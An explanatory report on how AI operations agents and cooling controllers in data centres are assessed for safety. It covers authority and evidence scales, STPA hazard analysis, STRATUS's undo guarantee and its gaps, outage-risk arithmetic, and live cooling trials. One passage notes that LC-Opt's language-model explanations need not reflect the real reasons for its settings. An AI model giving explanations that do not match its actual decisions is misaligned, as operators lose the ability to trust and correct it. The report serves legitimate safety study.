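# Safety and assurance of AI operations in data centres and critical digital infrastructure

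## How data centres are run and what AI does in them

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Banks, phone companies, hospitals and shops rely on these computers, and much of their work stops when the computers stop. Keeping the computers running takes two layers of work, usually done by different teams. One team looks after the facility plant (the cooling, power and fire-protection equipment). Another looks after the digital services, the software that handles card payments, phone calls and web searches.

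AI is used in both layers, mostly to predict or advise. In some cases, an operations agent also changes the running system. An operations agent is an AI system that chooses its own next observation or action while running or repairing infrastructure. If it makes a wrong choice when changing the system, it can cut off the people who depend on that system.

### The facility plant

Almost all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. Air-handling units usually remove it by blowing cool air at the servers' inlets and drawing hot air from their outlets, and a chiller plant supplies those units with cold water (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI*). Racks of AI processors can draw 50 or even 100 kilowatts each, so operators increasingly cool them by pumping coolant into the servers. Electricity passes through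 an uninterruptible power supply, which bridges short interruptions, and then through distribution units to the racks. The same power system feeds the cooling devices, so one electrical fault can threaten both the servers and their cooling.

This equipment is controlled in layers, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes for heating and cooling plant in general. In the lowest layer, sensors turn temperature, pressure and flow into electrical signals, and actuators move valves and fans. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the signals and run fixed programs. Supervisory software lets staff monitor and adjust the plant, and a building-management system connects the separate control loops so that they share information and commands.

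Each loop typically holds a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature. The standard method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The controller measures the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and reading, and computes its output as

*u* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*d·d*e*/d*t*

so that it responds to the present error, to the error that has built up over time and to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants, and the loop then needs no further decisions from anyone.

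Cao and colleagues point out that a loop like this keeps a hall at its setpoint without taking account of how much power it uses, and that most management software predicts too poorly for staff to know whether a higher setpoint would save electricity without overheating servers. AI in the plant mainly fills that gap. A model can forecast temperatures under a proposed setpoint, or identify a battery or server that is likely to fail. A more autonomous system chooses the setpoints itself, while the PID loop below it still moves the valve.

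*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) puts the plant's sampling and control intervals on the order of minutes, which leaves time to check a proposed setpoint against temperature limits and equipment capacity. If a change goes wrong, an operator can restore the old setpoint at once, but the hall still takes time to cool. Training data is another difficulty, because operators run their plants by established practice and their records contain little about unusual conditions. A model trained on those records therefore learns least about the conditions in which a mistake would matter most.

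### The digital services

A large online service consists of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. Software such as Kubernetes places them on machines, starts more copies when demand rises, and keeps comparing the system's actual state with the state engineers have asked for. Kubernetes is a control plane, which means it configures and directs other systems rather than carrying user traffic itself. A bad instruction to a control plane can reach thousands of healthy machines. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the set of users and systems that one wrong action can affect.

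Staff cannot observe a distributed service directly, so they infer its state from telemetry, the measurements, logs and request traces that its parts send out. The tools for observing a service often sit alongside the tools for changing it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the running of online services, gives the example of a service mesh, a layer of software that routes requests between microservices. The same interfaces that show the routes and retry rules can also change them. Zhao, Qian and colleagues therefore insist on separating read access from write access, the permission to change a running system.

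Besides monitoring and scheduling, daily work includes deployment, which means releasing new versions and settings. Engineers limit the risk by applying a change to a small part of the system first, a practice called a canary release, so that they can detect harm before the change spreads. If they find harm, they perform a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. A rollback is usually the safest repair, but it can also go wrong. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, warn against rolling back a program while its service is receiving new configuration. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper, add that when dozens of changes have followed the last good version, a rollback may remove a security fix along with the fault. A further precaution for an operations agent is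 shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live data and the operator records its proposed actions instead of executing them.

### How much failure a service may have

Availability is the share of time a service works, or uptime divided by uptime plus downtime. A 365-day year has 525,600 minutes, so a service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for 0.01% of that, or about 52.6 minutes.

This measure means little for a service spread across the world, because some part of it is nearly always up. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, its discipline of running services), instead measures the share of requests that succeed. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

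A service-level objective is a stated target for a service's availability or speed over a period. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of an average search response in under 100 milliseconds. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows. If the objective is to answer 99.999% of a quarter's queries, the budget is 0.001% of them, and a fault that makes 0.0002% fail uses a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions while budget remains. Once it runs out, Google halts releases and puts the effort into testing and resilience. Failures count against the budget in the same way whether an agent's mistake or a power cut caused them.

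Availability targets explain much of the demand for automation. A 99.99% target allows about 13 minutes of complete outage per quarter. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas say that Google engineers usually have up to five minutes to acknowledge an alert, so more than a third of that allowance can pass before repair begins. An agent that starts work in seconds could save most of those five minutes, but one bad command from it could cause an outage that uses up the whole quarter's allowance.

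Availability is still a crude measure. It treats a failed sign-up the same as a failed automatic check for new email. Google also describes an address book that shows one user's private contacts to another, and says the right response may be to take the entire service down. An agent whose only goal was availability would keep the service running.

### One incident from alert to repair

Zhao and colleagues divide an incident into six stages: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. In their example, a team releases a new version of a payment service that keeps data in a temporary store with no size limit. As memory fills up, the program pauses more and more often to reclaim it, and payments slow down. The checkout program gets no answer in time, so it resends its requests. The extra traffic increases the delay until the service misses its objective and an alert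 goes off.

A predictive model works at or before the detection stage, scoring the data that engineers supply. It might flag the abnormal delay or forecast that memory will run out. During triage, software or staff group the related alerts into one incident and route it to a team. Localisation then ranks components by how likely they are to contain the cause. A model can easily rank the wrong component first, because retries and queues can make a component affected by the fault look more abnormal than the one that caused it. In this case, the model might wrongly rank checkout first.

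An advisory assistant is most useful in diagnosis, which has to explain how a fault happened. It could find the recent release, summarise similar incidents and suggest a rollback, leaving an engineer to judge the suggestion and carry it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a read-only system at Google that has about two minutes after an alert to gather recent changes, related anomalies and possible causes, with links to the underlying data.

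An operations agent chooses what to look at next. After finding the delay, it can request traces, compare memory use in the old and new versions, reject unusually high customer demand as the cause, and call an engineer if the evidence still fits several causes. If it has write access, it can then mitigate the problem.

In the payment case, a restart empties the memory and speeds up payments for a while, but the fault returns unless a rollback removes the cause. Even after a rollback, Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when it meets its objective again and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable length. A message that the rollback command succeeded does not prove this. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after acting, then checks whether the alert has cleared and investigates again if it has not. Such a check could accept the restart as a fix if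 the waiting period ended before the memory filled up again.

Learning closes the incident: the team adds a test for unlimited stores, perhaps, or an earlier alarm on memory.

The stages do not always come in this order. Engineers at Google often mitigate an outage before they know its cause, as Carlesso and Medrano Llamas illustrate with a simulated one. Gemini CLI, a command-line AI assistant, proposed a restart. The engineer approved the restart, but it failed. The assistant then found that other jobs on the same group of machines were healthy, which suggested that the hardware was not at fault, and traced the problem to a recent configuration change. It drafted a reversal of that change for the engineer to review and submit. This was a demonstration by the tool's maker, and it does not show how often the tool succeeds.

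In a shorter article, also called *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser state as a design principle that Google need not replace ordinary automation with AI where the automation already does a job well enough.

### Authority levels

The same language model could have written the advice in one of these cases and executed the command in another. Because the risks are very different, Zhao and colleagues grade systems by authority, which they define as the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision.

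| Level | What the system may do | What people still do | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Ranks the likely sources of delay |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select evidence and carry out every action | Suggests a rollback |
| L2: read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, round after round | Approve conclusions and make all changes | Compares memory in both versions and names the release |
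| L3: supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, or execute it after approval | Authorise each change | Rolls back once an engineer agrees |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the limits and review exceptions | Rolls back a canary, checks it, then continues or stops |

Existing systems illustrate most of the levels. DeepLog, which learns the normal order of log messages and flags departures from it, is at L0. RCACopilot is at L1 because it gathers diagnostic data by a fixed procedure before a language model proposes a cause. RCAgent, which Alibaba Cloud uses for investigations, is at L2 because it picks its own tools but changes nothing. The survey's audit of 22 systems found none at L3, though the Gemini CLI session above fits the description. STRATUS, a group of agents that can repair a cloud service and undo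 their own changes, is at L4.

The scale was designed for software but also applies to the facility plant. A model that recommends a water temperature to a technician has L1 authority, while one that writes setpoints by itself within a fixed range has L4 authority.

An agent's action envelope specifies which actions it may take, on which targets and within what limits. In the survey's notation, any action *a*ₜ the agent chooses at time *t* must belong to *A*ₜ^allowed, the set of actions it may take without a new human decision. Further evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis but cannot enlarge that set.

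*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar ladder from permissions. It writes each rung as *A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ^read, *T*ₖ^write, *G*ₖ), where the three terms are the tools that can only read, the tools that can write, and the checks that the agent cannot bypass. It also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. This matters because a draft does no harm until a person or a system executes it.

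Google's papers use different level numbers from the table. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use a scale from L0 to L4, on which a human approves each action at L2 and the system acts alone in well-defined cases at L3. These levels correspond roughly to L3 and L4 in the table. On Google's scale, AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. All levels from here on are those of Zhao and colleagues.

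### Evidence grades

Authority describes what a system may do. Zhao and colleagues have a second scale for how well the system does it.

| Grade | Kind of evaluation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | A design or proposal without a test | That the design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1: benchmark | Public or constructed test cases, including deliberate faults | How accurate systems are relative to one another | Behaviour in natural failures |
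| E2: production replay | Past incidents or telemetry, offline | Accuracy on realistic cases | Performance without hindsight |
| E3: deployment or user study | Live use, shadow mode or a study with staff | That people use the system | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4: controlled outcome | A forward-looking canary or comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | The effect on outcomes | Effects beyond the actions and conditions in the comparison |

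Bilal and colleagues propose a scheme of checks for each rung of their ladder, which is at E0 and which they label as their own synthesis. STRATUS has E1 evidence, from interactive test environments. An early trial of language models on more than 40,000 past Microsoft incidents is at E2. Nissist, which executes steps from troubleshooting guides, reached E3 through a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Narya, which predates the present generation of agents, is the survey's only example of E4. It predicts failures of the physical machines in a cloud and acts early to prevent interruptions to the virtual machines on them. Its developers compared outcomes in production over fifteen months.

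A grade applies only to the component that was evaluated. RCACopilot's data collector ran in production, but its developers tested its diagnosis on old incidents, so the collector's use in production does not raise the diagnosis's grade. A high authority level also does not imply strong evidence. STRATUS combines L4 authority with an E1 evaluation, and both surveys find that evidence gets thinner as authority rises. One reason is that measuring what an agent's actions do to a live service exposes the service to the agent's errors.

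Success in a test does not establish safety in production, so the following sections group the evidence by type, from hazard analysis and trials to outage reports and official requirements. A benchmark usually contains one deliberate fault and a known list of possible causes, whereas a real incident may have several interacting causes, some of them at another company. A wrong answer about a recorded incident also does no harm, but each action during a live incident changes both the service and the telemetry used for the next decision.

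Payments and telemetry recur as examples throughout, payments because people depend on them directly and telemetry because every repair depends on it. When payments fail, a customer cannot buy food or a worker waits for wages, whatever the monthly availability figure. Missing telemetry limits diagnosis because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, reasoning cannot recover information that nobody recorded. An agent without the decisive measurement can request another one or report that it cannot tell the remaining causes apart. If the outage has also taken down the monitoring system, the agent can only report that it cannot tell.

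## Hazard analysis and formal guarantees

Operators can use hazard analysis and formal guarantees to assess an operations agent before it touches a live system. Hazard analysis identifies which of the agent's commands could do harm, and in what circumstances. A formal guarantee is narrower but stronger, because it proves that one kind of harm cannot happen as long as certain assumptions hold. The proof does not apply to a system that breaks those assumptions, and neither method gives the probability of harm.

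### Which commands could do harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method from MIT, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that STPA treats safety as a control problem rather than a matter of reliable components. A search for broken parts would miss accidents that can happen when every part works as designed but the parts together do something dangerous.

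Google now uses the method on its own services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024), a USENIX article, attributes this to the limits of error budgets. These suit a web service that can tolerate a few failed requests, but Google's products now risk losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions and works out how each could occur. For example, if an agent removes servers from service when they look faulty, the loss is that customers cannot pay, and the hazard is that the remaining servers cannot carry the traffic. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, so a service that runs short of servers at 3 a.m. is already in a hazard state, even if nothing fails until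 the shops open.

In the control structure, the agent sends Kubernetes a command to remove a server, Kubernetes moves the server's work elsewhere, and the agent receives the result through telemetry. Slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, show a similar loop controlled by a human engineer, whose feedback includes complaints passed on from customers. An agent in the engineer's place does not receive these complaints unless someone connects it to the support system.

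STPA has only four types of unsafe control action. For the server-removing agent they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a server in service while it corrupts payment records | Remove a server within a set time of confirmed corruption, or call an engineer |
| Wrongly given | The agent removes a server when the others cannot carry its traffic | Keep enough healthy capacity for the expected peak |
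| Wrongly timed | The agent removes a server before another machine has copied its data | Confirm the copy first |
| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | The agent keeps a repaired server out through the evening peak, or stops halfway through moving its work | Set an end time for each removal and check that each move has finished |

The duration of an action matters for human operators too. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) give the example of an engineer who stops a rollback before it finishes, leaving part of the service running the faulty version.

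*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) calls the entries in the last column controller constraints. Engineers can build some of them into software outside the agent. For example, a simple program can count the healthy servers and block a removal that would leave too few. The constraint in the first row is harder to build this way, because a permission check cannot make an agent act on a problem it has missed.

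The last step is to work out how an unsafe action could occur. The agent might reason badly or receive bad data. Its command might never reach the server, or the server might not respond as expected. Google's engineers have found that the feedback path is often less well understood than the command path, and an outage in 2021 illustrates the danger. A program called the quota rightsizer cuts a service's share of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, working as designed, calculated a quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no warning of the pending cut. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

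In STPA, each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four groups of causes, so *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios in a small system with 20 commands. Falzone reports that each analysis at Google takes weeks of engineering time and that hundreds of scenarios were found before they caused an outage, though nobody can know how many of them would have happened.

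Hazard analysis involves so much repetitive work that analysts may want to give it to a language model. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out STPA and a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), on its own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but both models failed to reason about the system as a whole and to follow up on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step starts from the results of the previous one.

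Kaya and colleagues studied language models as safety analysts, not as agents that run cloud services. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) misreports the study as a safety assessment of cloud agents, and credits it with finding that such agents lose track of context during cascading failures and may issue destabilising commands. That hazard is plausible, but the study did not test for it.

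*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies both STPA and FRAM to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. Analysts use STPA to find gaps in the controls, and FRAM to find ways that ordinary variation in several tasks can add up to harm even when every control works as designed. In FRAM, the analyst describes each task by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and whatever regulates it.

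The problem for the server-removing agent might be the time limits. Suppose telemetry can arrive up to three minutes late and the agent decides every minute, both of which are normal. When the delay is longest, the agent could remove three servers before the effect of the first removal appears in its data.

### How a sensible repair can enlarge an outage

An agent that removes servers can set off the same loop of resent requests and growing delay as in the payment incident.

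Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 850 a second in total. Two servers slow to half speed, and the agent removes them. The other eight can handle only 800 requests a second, so 50 fail in the first second. If customers' software resends each failed request a second later, the servers receive 900 requests in the next second and 950 in the one after. If the agent had kept the two slow servers, the ten could have handled 900 requests a second and no requests would have failed.

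The eight healthy servers are now overloaded and therefore slow, so an agent that removes slow servers may remove them too and make things worse.

Two controllers can also work against each other. Suppose a performance agent adds servers whenever average use is above 60%, and a cost agent removes them whenever it is below 70%. Each rule is reasonable alone, but at least one agent will act at every level of use, so together they will add and remove servers for as long as they run. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of Cisco imagines a similar conflict that takes down a database in two minutes. The scenario is invented, and Vaccaro sells ways to monitor such systems, but he also cites a real outage at Amazon Web Services in which two automated systems each worked correctly and the timing between them caused the failure.

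Hazard analysis has so far been less useful here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists systems with several AI agents among the cases it has not fully addressed. Some precautions are still obvious, such as giving one controller sole charge of the number of servers and having it wait longer than the telemetry delay after each change.

Operators could have other agents review each command to catch such mistakes, but how much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 10% of harmful commands. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.1% of harmful commands. If half of each reviewer's errors instead come from a cause that affects all three, such as an out-of-date capacity figure or a weakness of the model they share, all three approve at least 5%, which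 is fifty times as many.

Agents that work in sequence have a related problem. Noor and colleagues describe how one agent can build on another's small error, so that a slightly wrong plan keeps later agents working towards an impossible goal. Giving the agents different roles does not help if they all read the same telemetry through the same model. A fixed capacity check works better because it does not share the model's errors, but it still needs its own source of data.

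### Transactional Non-Regression

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead accept that an agent will sometimes choose a bad repair. In *STRATUS*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they try to guarantee that a bad repair cannot leave the system worse off.

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. A detection agent detects the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for its cause. Neither may issue commands that change the system. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it does not work. Ordinary program code, not a language model, selects which agent runs next.

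To compare states of the system, Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service-level agreements and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are all positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

The mitigation agent makes its changes in transactions, a database term for groups of steps that either all take effect or are all reversed. It records the current state, *s*_pre, then runs its commands in order, leaving the system in state *s*_post. If the system has not crashed and μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre), the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

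The property that Chen and colleagues call Transactional Non-Regression concerns the states that other agents can see between transactions. If *s*₀ is the state in which the detection agent first observed the failure, then

μ(*s*) ≤ μ(*s*₀) for every visible state *s*.

It rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the system at any moment, and it has exclusive access while it does.
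- **Faithful undo.** The undo operation *U* restores the recorded state exactly, so that *U*(*s*_post) = *s*_pre.
- **Bounded risk.** A transaction contains at most *K* commands. STRATUS sets *K* to 20.

The proof is by induction. The property holds at the start because the first visible state is *s*₀ itself. Reading telemetry changes nothing, so it cannot raise the severity. A successful transaction cannot raise it either, because of the rule for keeping changes, and a failed one restores the previous state. So no visible state can be more severe than the original. The proof does not need the third assumption, which limits how much the agent can do before it has to check the result.

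In one of the paper's worked examples of the rule, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 while capacity is down, then lowers it to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, installing a broken version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the state that scored 15.

The other agents never see the 30, but customers' payments can fail throughout the transaction. The guarantee does not limit how bad things get during that time. It also does not limit how long the transaction lasts, because *K* is a number of commands rather than minutes.

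Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, using the language model GPT-4o, on two test suites of simulated cloud failures. It repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 in ITBench. They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired only 2 of the 13 failures when it had a single attempt, and 3 when it could try again without first undoing the failed attempt. Failed repairs evidently left changes behind that made the next attempt harder.

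On ITBench, undo did not change the number of successful repairs. In eight of the problems, the fault the testers had introduced disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs, so the system rarely needed a repair risky enough to reverse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix persistent real faults, such as a wrong configuration. The measured benefit of undo therefore comes from only 13 simulated problems.

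### Where the guarantee breaks

Undo can restore a configuration because Kubernetes keeps a description of what should be running, but it cannot recreate deleted records. STRATUS blocks some destructive commands and makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, but Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The severity score might not reflect the loss, either. If an agent replaced a damaged payments database with an empty one, the alerts could clear and every health check could pass. STRATUS would then count the repair as an improvement and keep it.

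Undoing a repair does not recall messages that the repair has already caused a service to send. Suppose a repair leads a payment service to send an instruction to another bank, and the agent then undoes the repair. Restoring the old state may erase the service's record of the instruction, so the service could send it again and the customer would pay twice. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but that is a new transaction, which can also fail. Chen and colleagues likewise note that outside interactions may need more than a simple undo.

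STRATUS uses a lock to make its own agents take turns, but the lock does not stop an engineer or another program from changing the system. Suppose an agent records that three copies of the payment program are running and then begins a repair. Meanwhile, an automatic scaler raises the number of copies to twelve to handle lunchtime traffic. If the repair fails, the undo restores the recorded three copies and causes an outage. A safer version would first check whether another program or a person had changed the setting, and call an engineer if so.

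The proof also assumes that nothing changes while the agents are only reading. In the payment incident, memory kept filling whether or not anyone issued a command, so severity could have risen above its original level during diagnosis. Transactional Non-Regression limits the lasting damage from the agent's own commands, but the service can still get worse for other reasons.

### How rare a bad outage has to be

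Neither a hazard analysis nor a proof is enough to decide whether an agent is worth using, because the alternative is a person, who also makes mistakes and takes longer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how safe the agent would have to be.

Suppose a person repairs an outage in 60 minutes. The agent repairs it in 5 minutes with probability 0.78. Sometimes it fails harmlessly, and the outage lasts 65 minutes because a person starts 5 minutes late. With probability *h*, it does something that turns the outage into one of 780 minutes, or 13 hours. The mean downtime in minutes is

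0.78 × 5 + (0.22 − *h*) × 65 + *h* × 780 = 18.2 + 715*h*

This equals the person's 60 minutes when *h* = 41.8/715, or about 5.8%. Below that, the agent has the better average.

Good estimates of *h* are hard to find. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, cites a 7.1% rate of errors caused by DualLane, an agent that had been in production for over a year. That is above the break-even point, but the two numbers measure different things, since many of DualLane's errors may have been minor. The review notes that every production report it found came from the operator that built the agent described in that report.

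Even a reliable estimate below 5.8% would not be enough, because the average hides the worst case. If the service has 50 such outages a year and they are independent of one another, the results are:

| Probability *h* of a 13-hour outage | Mean downtime per incident | Chance of at least one 13-hour outage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.9 minutes | 5% |
| 1% | 25.4 minutes | 39% |
| 2% | 32.5 minutes | 64% |
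| 5.8% | 59.7 minutes | 95% |

At 2%, the agent cuts mean downtime almost in half, but the operator should expect a 13-hour outage in most years. When a person does the repairs, no outage in this example lasts longer than an hour. If the firm's impact tolerance for payments is four hours, a 13-hour outage would exceed it.

To keep the yearly chance of a 13-hour outage to 1%, *h* would have to be about 0.02%, nearly 300 times lower than the break-even value. Demonstrating such a low *h* by counting incidents would take about 15,000 incidents without such an outage, at 95% confidence. Thirteen test problems without one would only show, with the same confidence, that *h* was below about 21%.

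Shortening a bad outage is usually easier than proving that it will almost never happen. Raising the agent's success rate from 78% to 90% raises the break-even value of *h* only from 5.8% to 6.9%, while halving the bad outage to 390 minutes raises it to 12.9%. An operator might do that by capping how many servers the agent can remove, or by rehearsing a manual recovery that does not depend on the agent's undo.

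## Trials of AI control over cooling and power

AI controllers have run live cooling plant for weeks or months, so operators have measured results as well as proofs and simulated failures. Most of these trials were meant to save energy, and they provide less evidence about safety. There is even less evidence for power equipment.

### The control problem

A cooling controller has to use as little energy as it can without letting the hall get too hot or humid, or running equipment outside its limits. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a constrained optimisation. Slightly simplified, the controller chooses its settings *a*ₜ to

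minimise the expected value of Σₜ *e*ₜ

subject to *x* ≤ *a*ₜ ≤ *y* and *c*(*s*ₜ, …, *s*ₜ₊ₕ) ≤ *u*

where *e*ₜ is the energy the plant uses in one five-minute step, *x* and *y* are the lowest and highest allowed settings, *s* stands for the sensor readings, and *c* is a quantity such as the highest temperature over the next *h* steps. In the data hall that *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* models, air must enter the servers at 18 to 27 °C and 30% to 60% relative humidity.

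A controller can check that its settings are within limits before it acts, but keeping later readings within limits depends on how accurately it can predict them. Luo and colleagues guaranteed that their system would meet its 59 limits on settings but considered it impossible to guarantee the 24 limits on readings.

Most of the savings come from balancing trade-offs between machines. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%. But the slower fan may need colder water, which makes the chiller use more power. A PID loop that controls only one machine cannot balance the fan's power use against the chiller's.

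### Three ways to choose the settings

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of a series of settings. The controller picks the best series, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, ran such a controller on a server floor at Google with a linear model:

*x*[*t*] = Σₖ *A*ₖ·*x*[*t*−*k*] + Σₖ *B*ₖ·*u*[*t*−*k*] + *C*·*d*[*t*−1]

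Here *x* holds the temperatures and air pressures, *u* the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* what the controller cannot change, such as the servers' power use. The sums run over the last five 30-second steps, and the controller learns the matrices *A*, *B* and *C* from data. At every step it minimises the squared gaps between predicted readings and their setpoints, plus a penalty for using the fans and water. The fans and valves have hard limits, but a high temperature only increases the total being minimised.

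In reinforcement learning (RL), a controller learns from experience which actions give good results over time. Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, learned to predict the plant's average power use and the highest or lowest value of each reading that had a limit. Every five minutes it sampled 100,000 possible settings and discarded those predicted to break a limit. From the rest it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but it sometimes tried one whose predicted results were less certain, to learn from the outcome.

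In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained their controller only on a data centre's past records. The controller receives a penalty of β·ln(1 + e^(*T* − ρ)) for each cold-aisle temperature *T*, where ρ is the safety threshold. The penalty is close to zero well below the threshold and grows steadily above it. As with the MPC controller, a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh the penalty for a slightly hot aisle.

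*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to control the plant. It fine-tunes the model on the decisions of a trained RL controller, so that the model issues similar settings and explains them in words. Operators may find such a controller easier to supervise, but the language model only imitates the RL controller. Its explanation need not match the reason for the original decision, so operators still have to check the setting itself. None of the live trials below used a language model.

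### What Google used

Google's 2016 report of a 40% cut in cooling energy prompted much of this research. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that the 2016 system had L1 authority, meaning it only made recommendations, which staff vetted and carried out. Staff found this too much work, and by August 2018 a new system with L4 authority was changing the settings itself at several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints.

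Later papers differ in how they describe Google's work. Lazic and colleagues call the earlier work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a predictive model of power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use. Gasparik and colleagues do not use the term reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind, say that their own RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. The 2018 system therefore seems to have been RL in the same sense as BCOOLER, in that it learned to predict the results of actions and then searched for the best one within its limits. The MPC controller was a separate project, which ran the fans and valves on the server floor.

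*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but their paper contains no such criticism. It also credits them with a 17.9% cost reduction. That figure refers to the mathematical cost that their controller minimised, which was 116.7, compared with 142.2 for the old controllers. The financial saving was 6% or 9%, depending on the version of the controller.

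The complaint about reproducibility is reasonable. *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (Electronics Cooling, 2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

### Results on live plant

| Trial | Design and duration | Baseline | Saving | Breaches of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasparik and colleagues | Before and after, nine months | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, in power per unit of cooling | No count given |
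| Lazic and colleagues | About a day for each version, against a week of the old controllers | Local PID loops | 6% and 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor | No count given |
| Luo and colleagues | Alternate days for three months, at each of two sites | Rules that engineers had tuned | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | About as many as the baseline |
| Zhan and colleagues | Separate periods with similar server load, over 2,000 hours in all | Local PID loops | 14% to 21% of the air-cooling units' energy | None observed |

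Luo and colleagues had the strongest design. They alternated daily between BCOOLER and the building's own control rules, excluded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Their sites were a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, where a wrong setting makes people uncomfortable but does not overheat servers. The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and the load high, because the cooling equipment was near full capacity and the controller had few options. At those times there would also be the least spare cooling to make up for a mistake.

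BCOOLER broke the limits on readings about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced, which is reassuring only if the old controller was safe enough. Some of the limits were so tight that neither controller could meet them.

Gasparik and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the baseline for outdoor temperature. If they did not, some of the rise in Google's savings from 12% to 30% may have come from the change of season. One of Google's operators praised the AI for using winter conditions to make colder water.

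Lazic and colleagues' comparison with the PID loops used only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about 74% of the data. This is fair for comparing the cost of steady running, but it leaves out the times when temperature and pressure were furthest from their targets, which matter most for safety.

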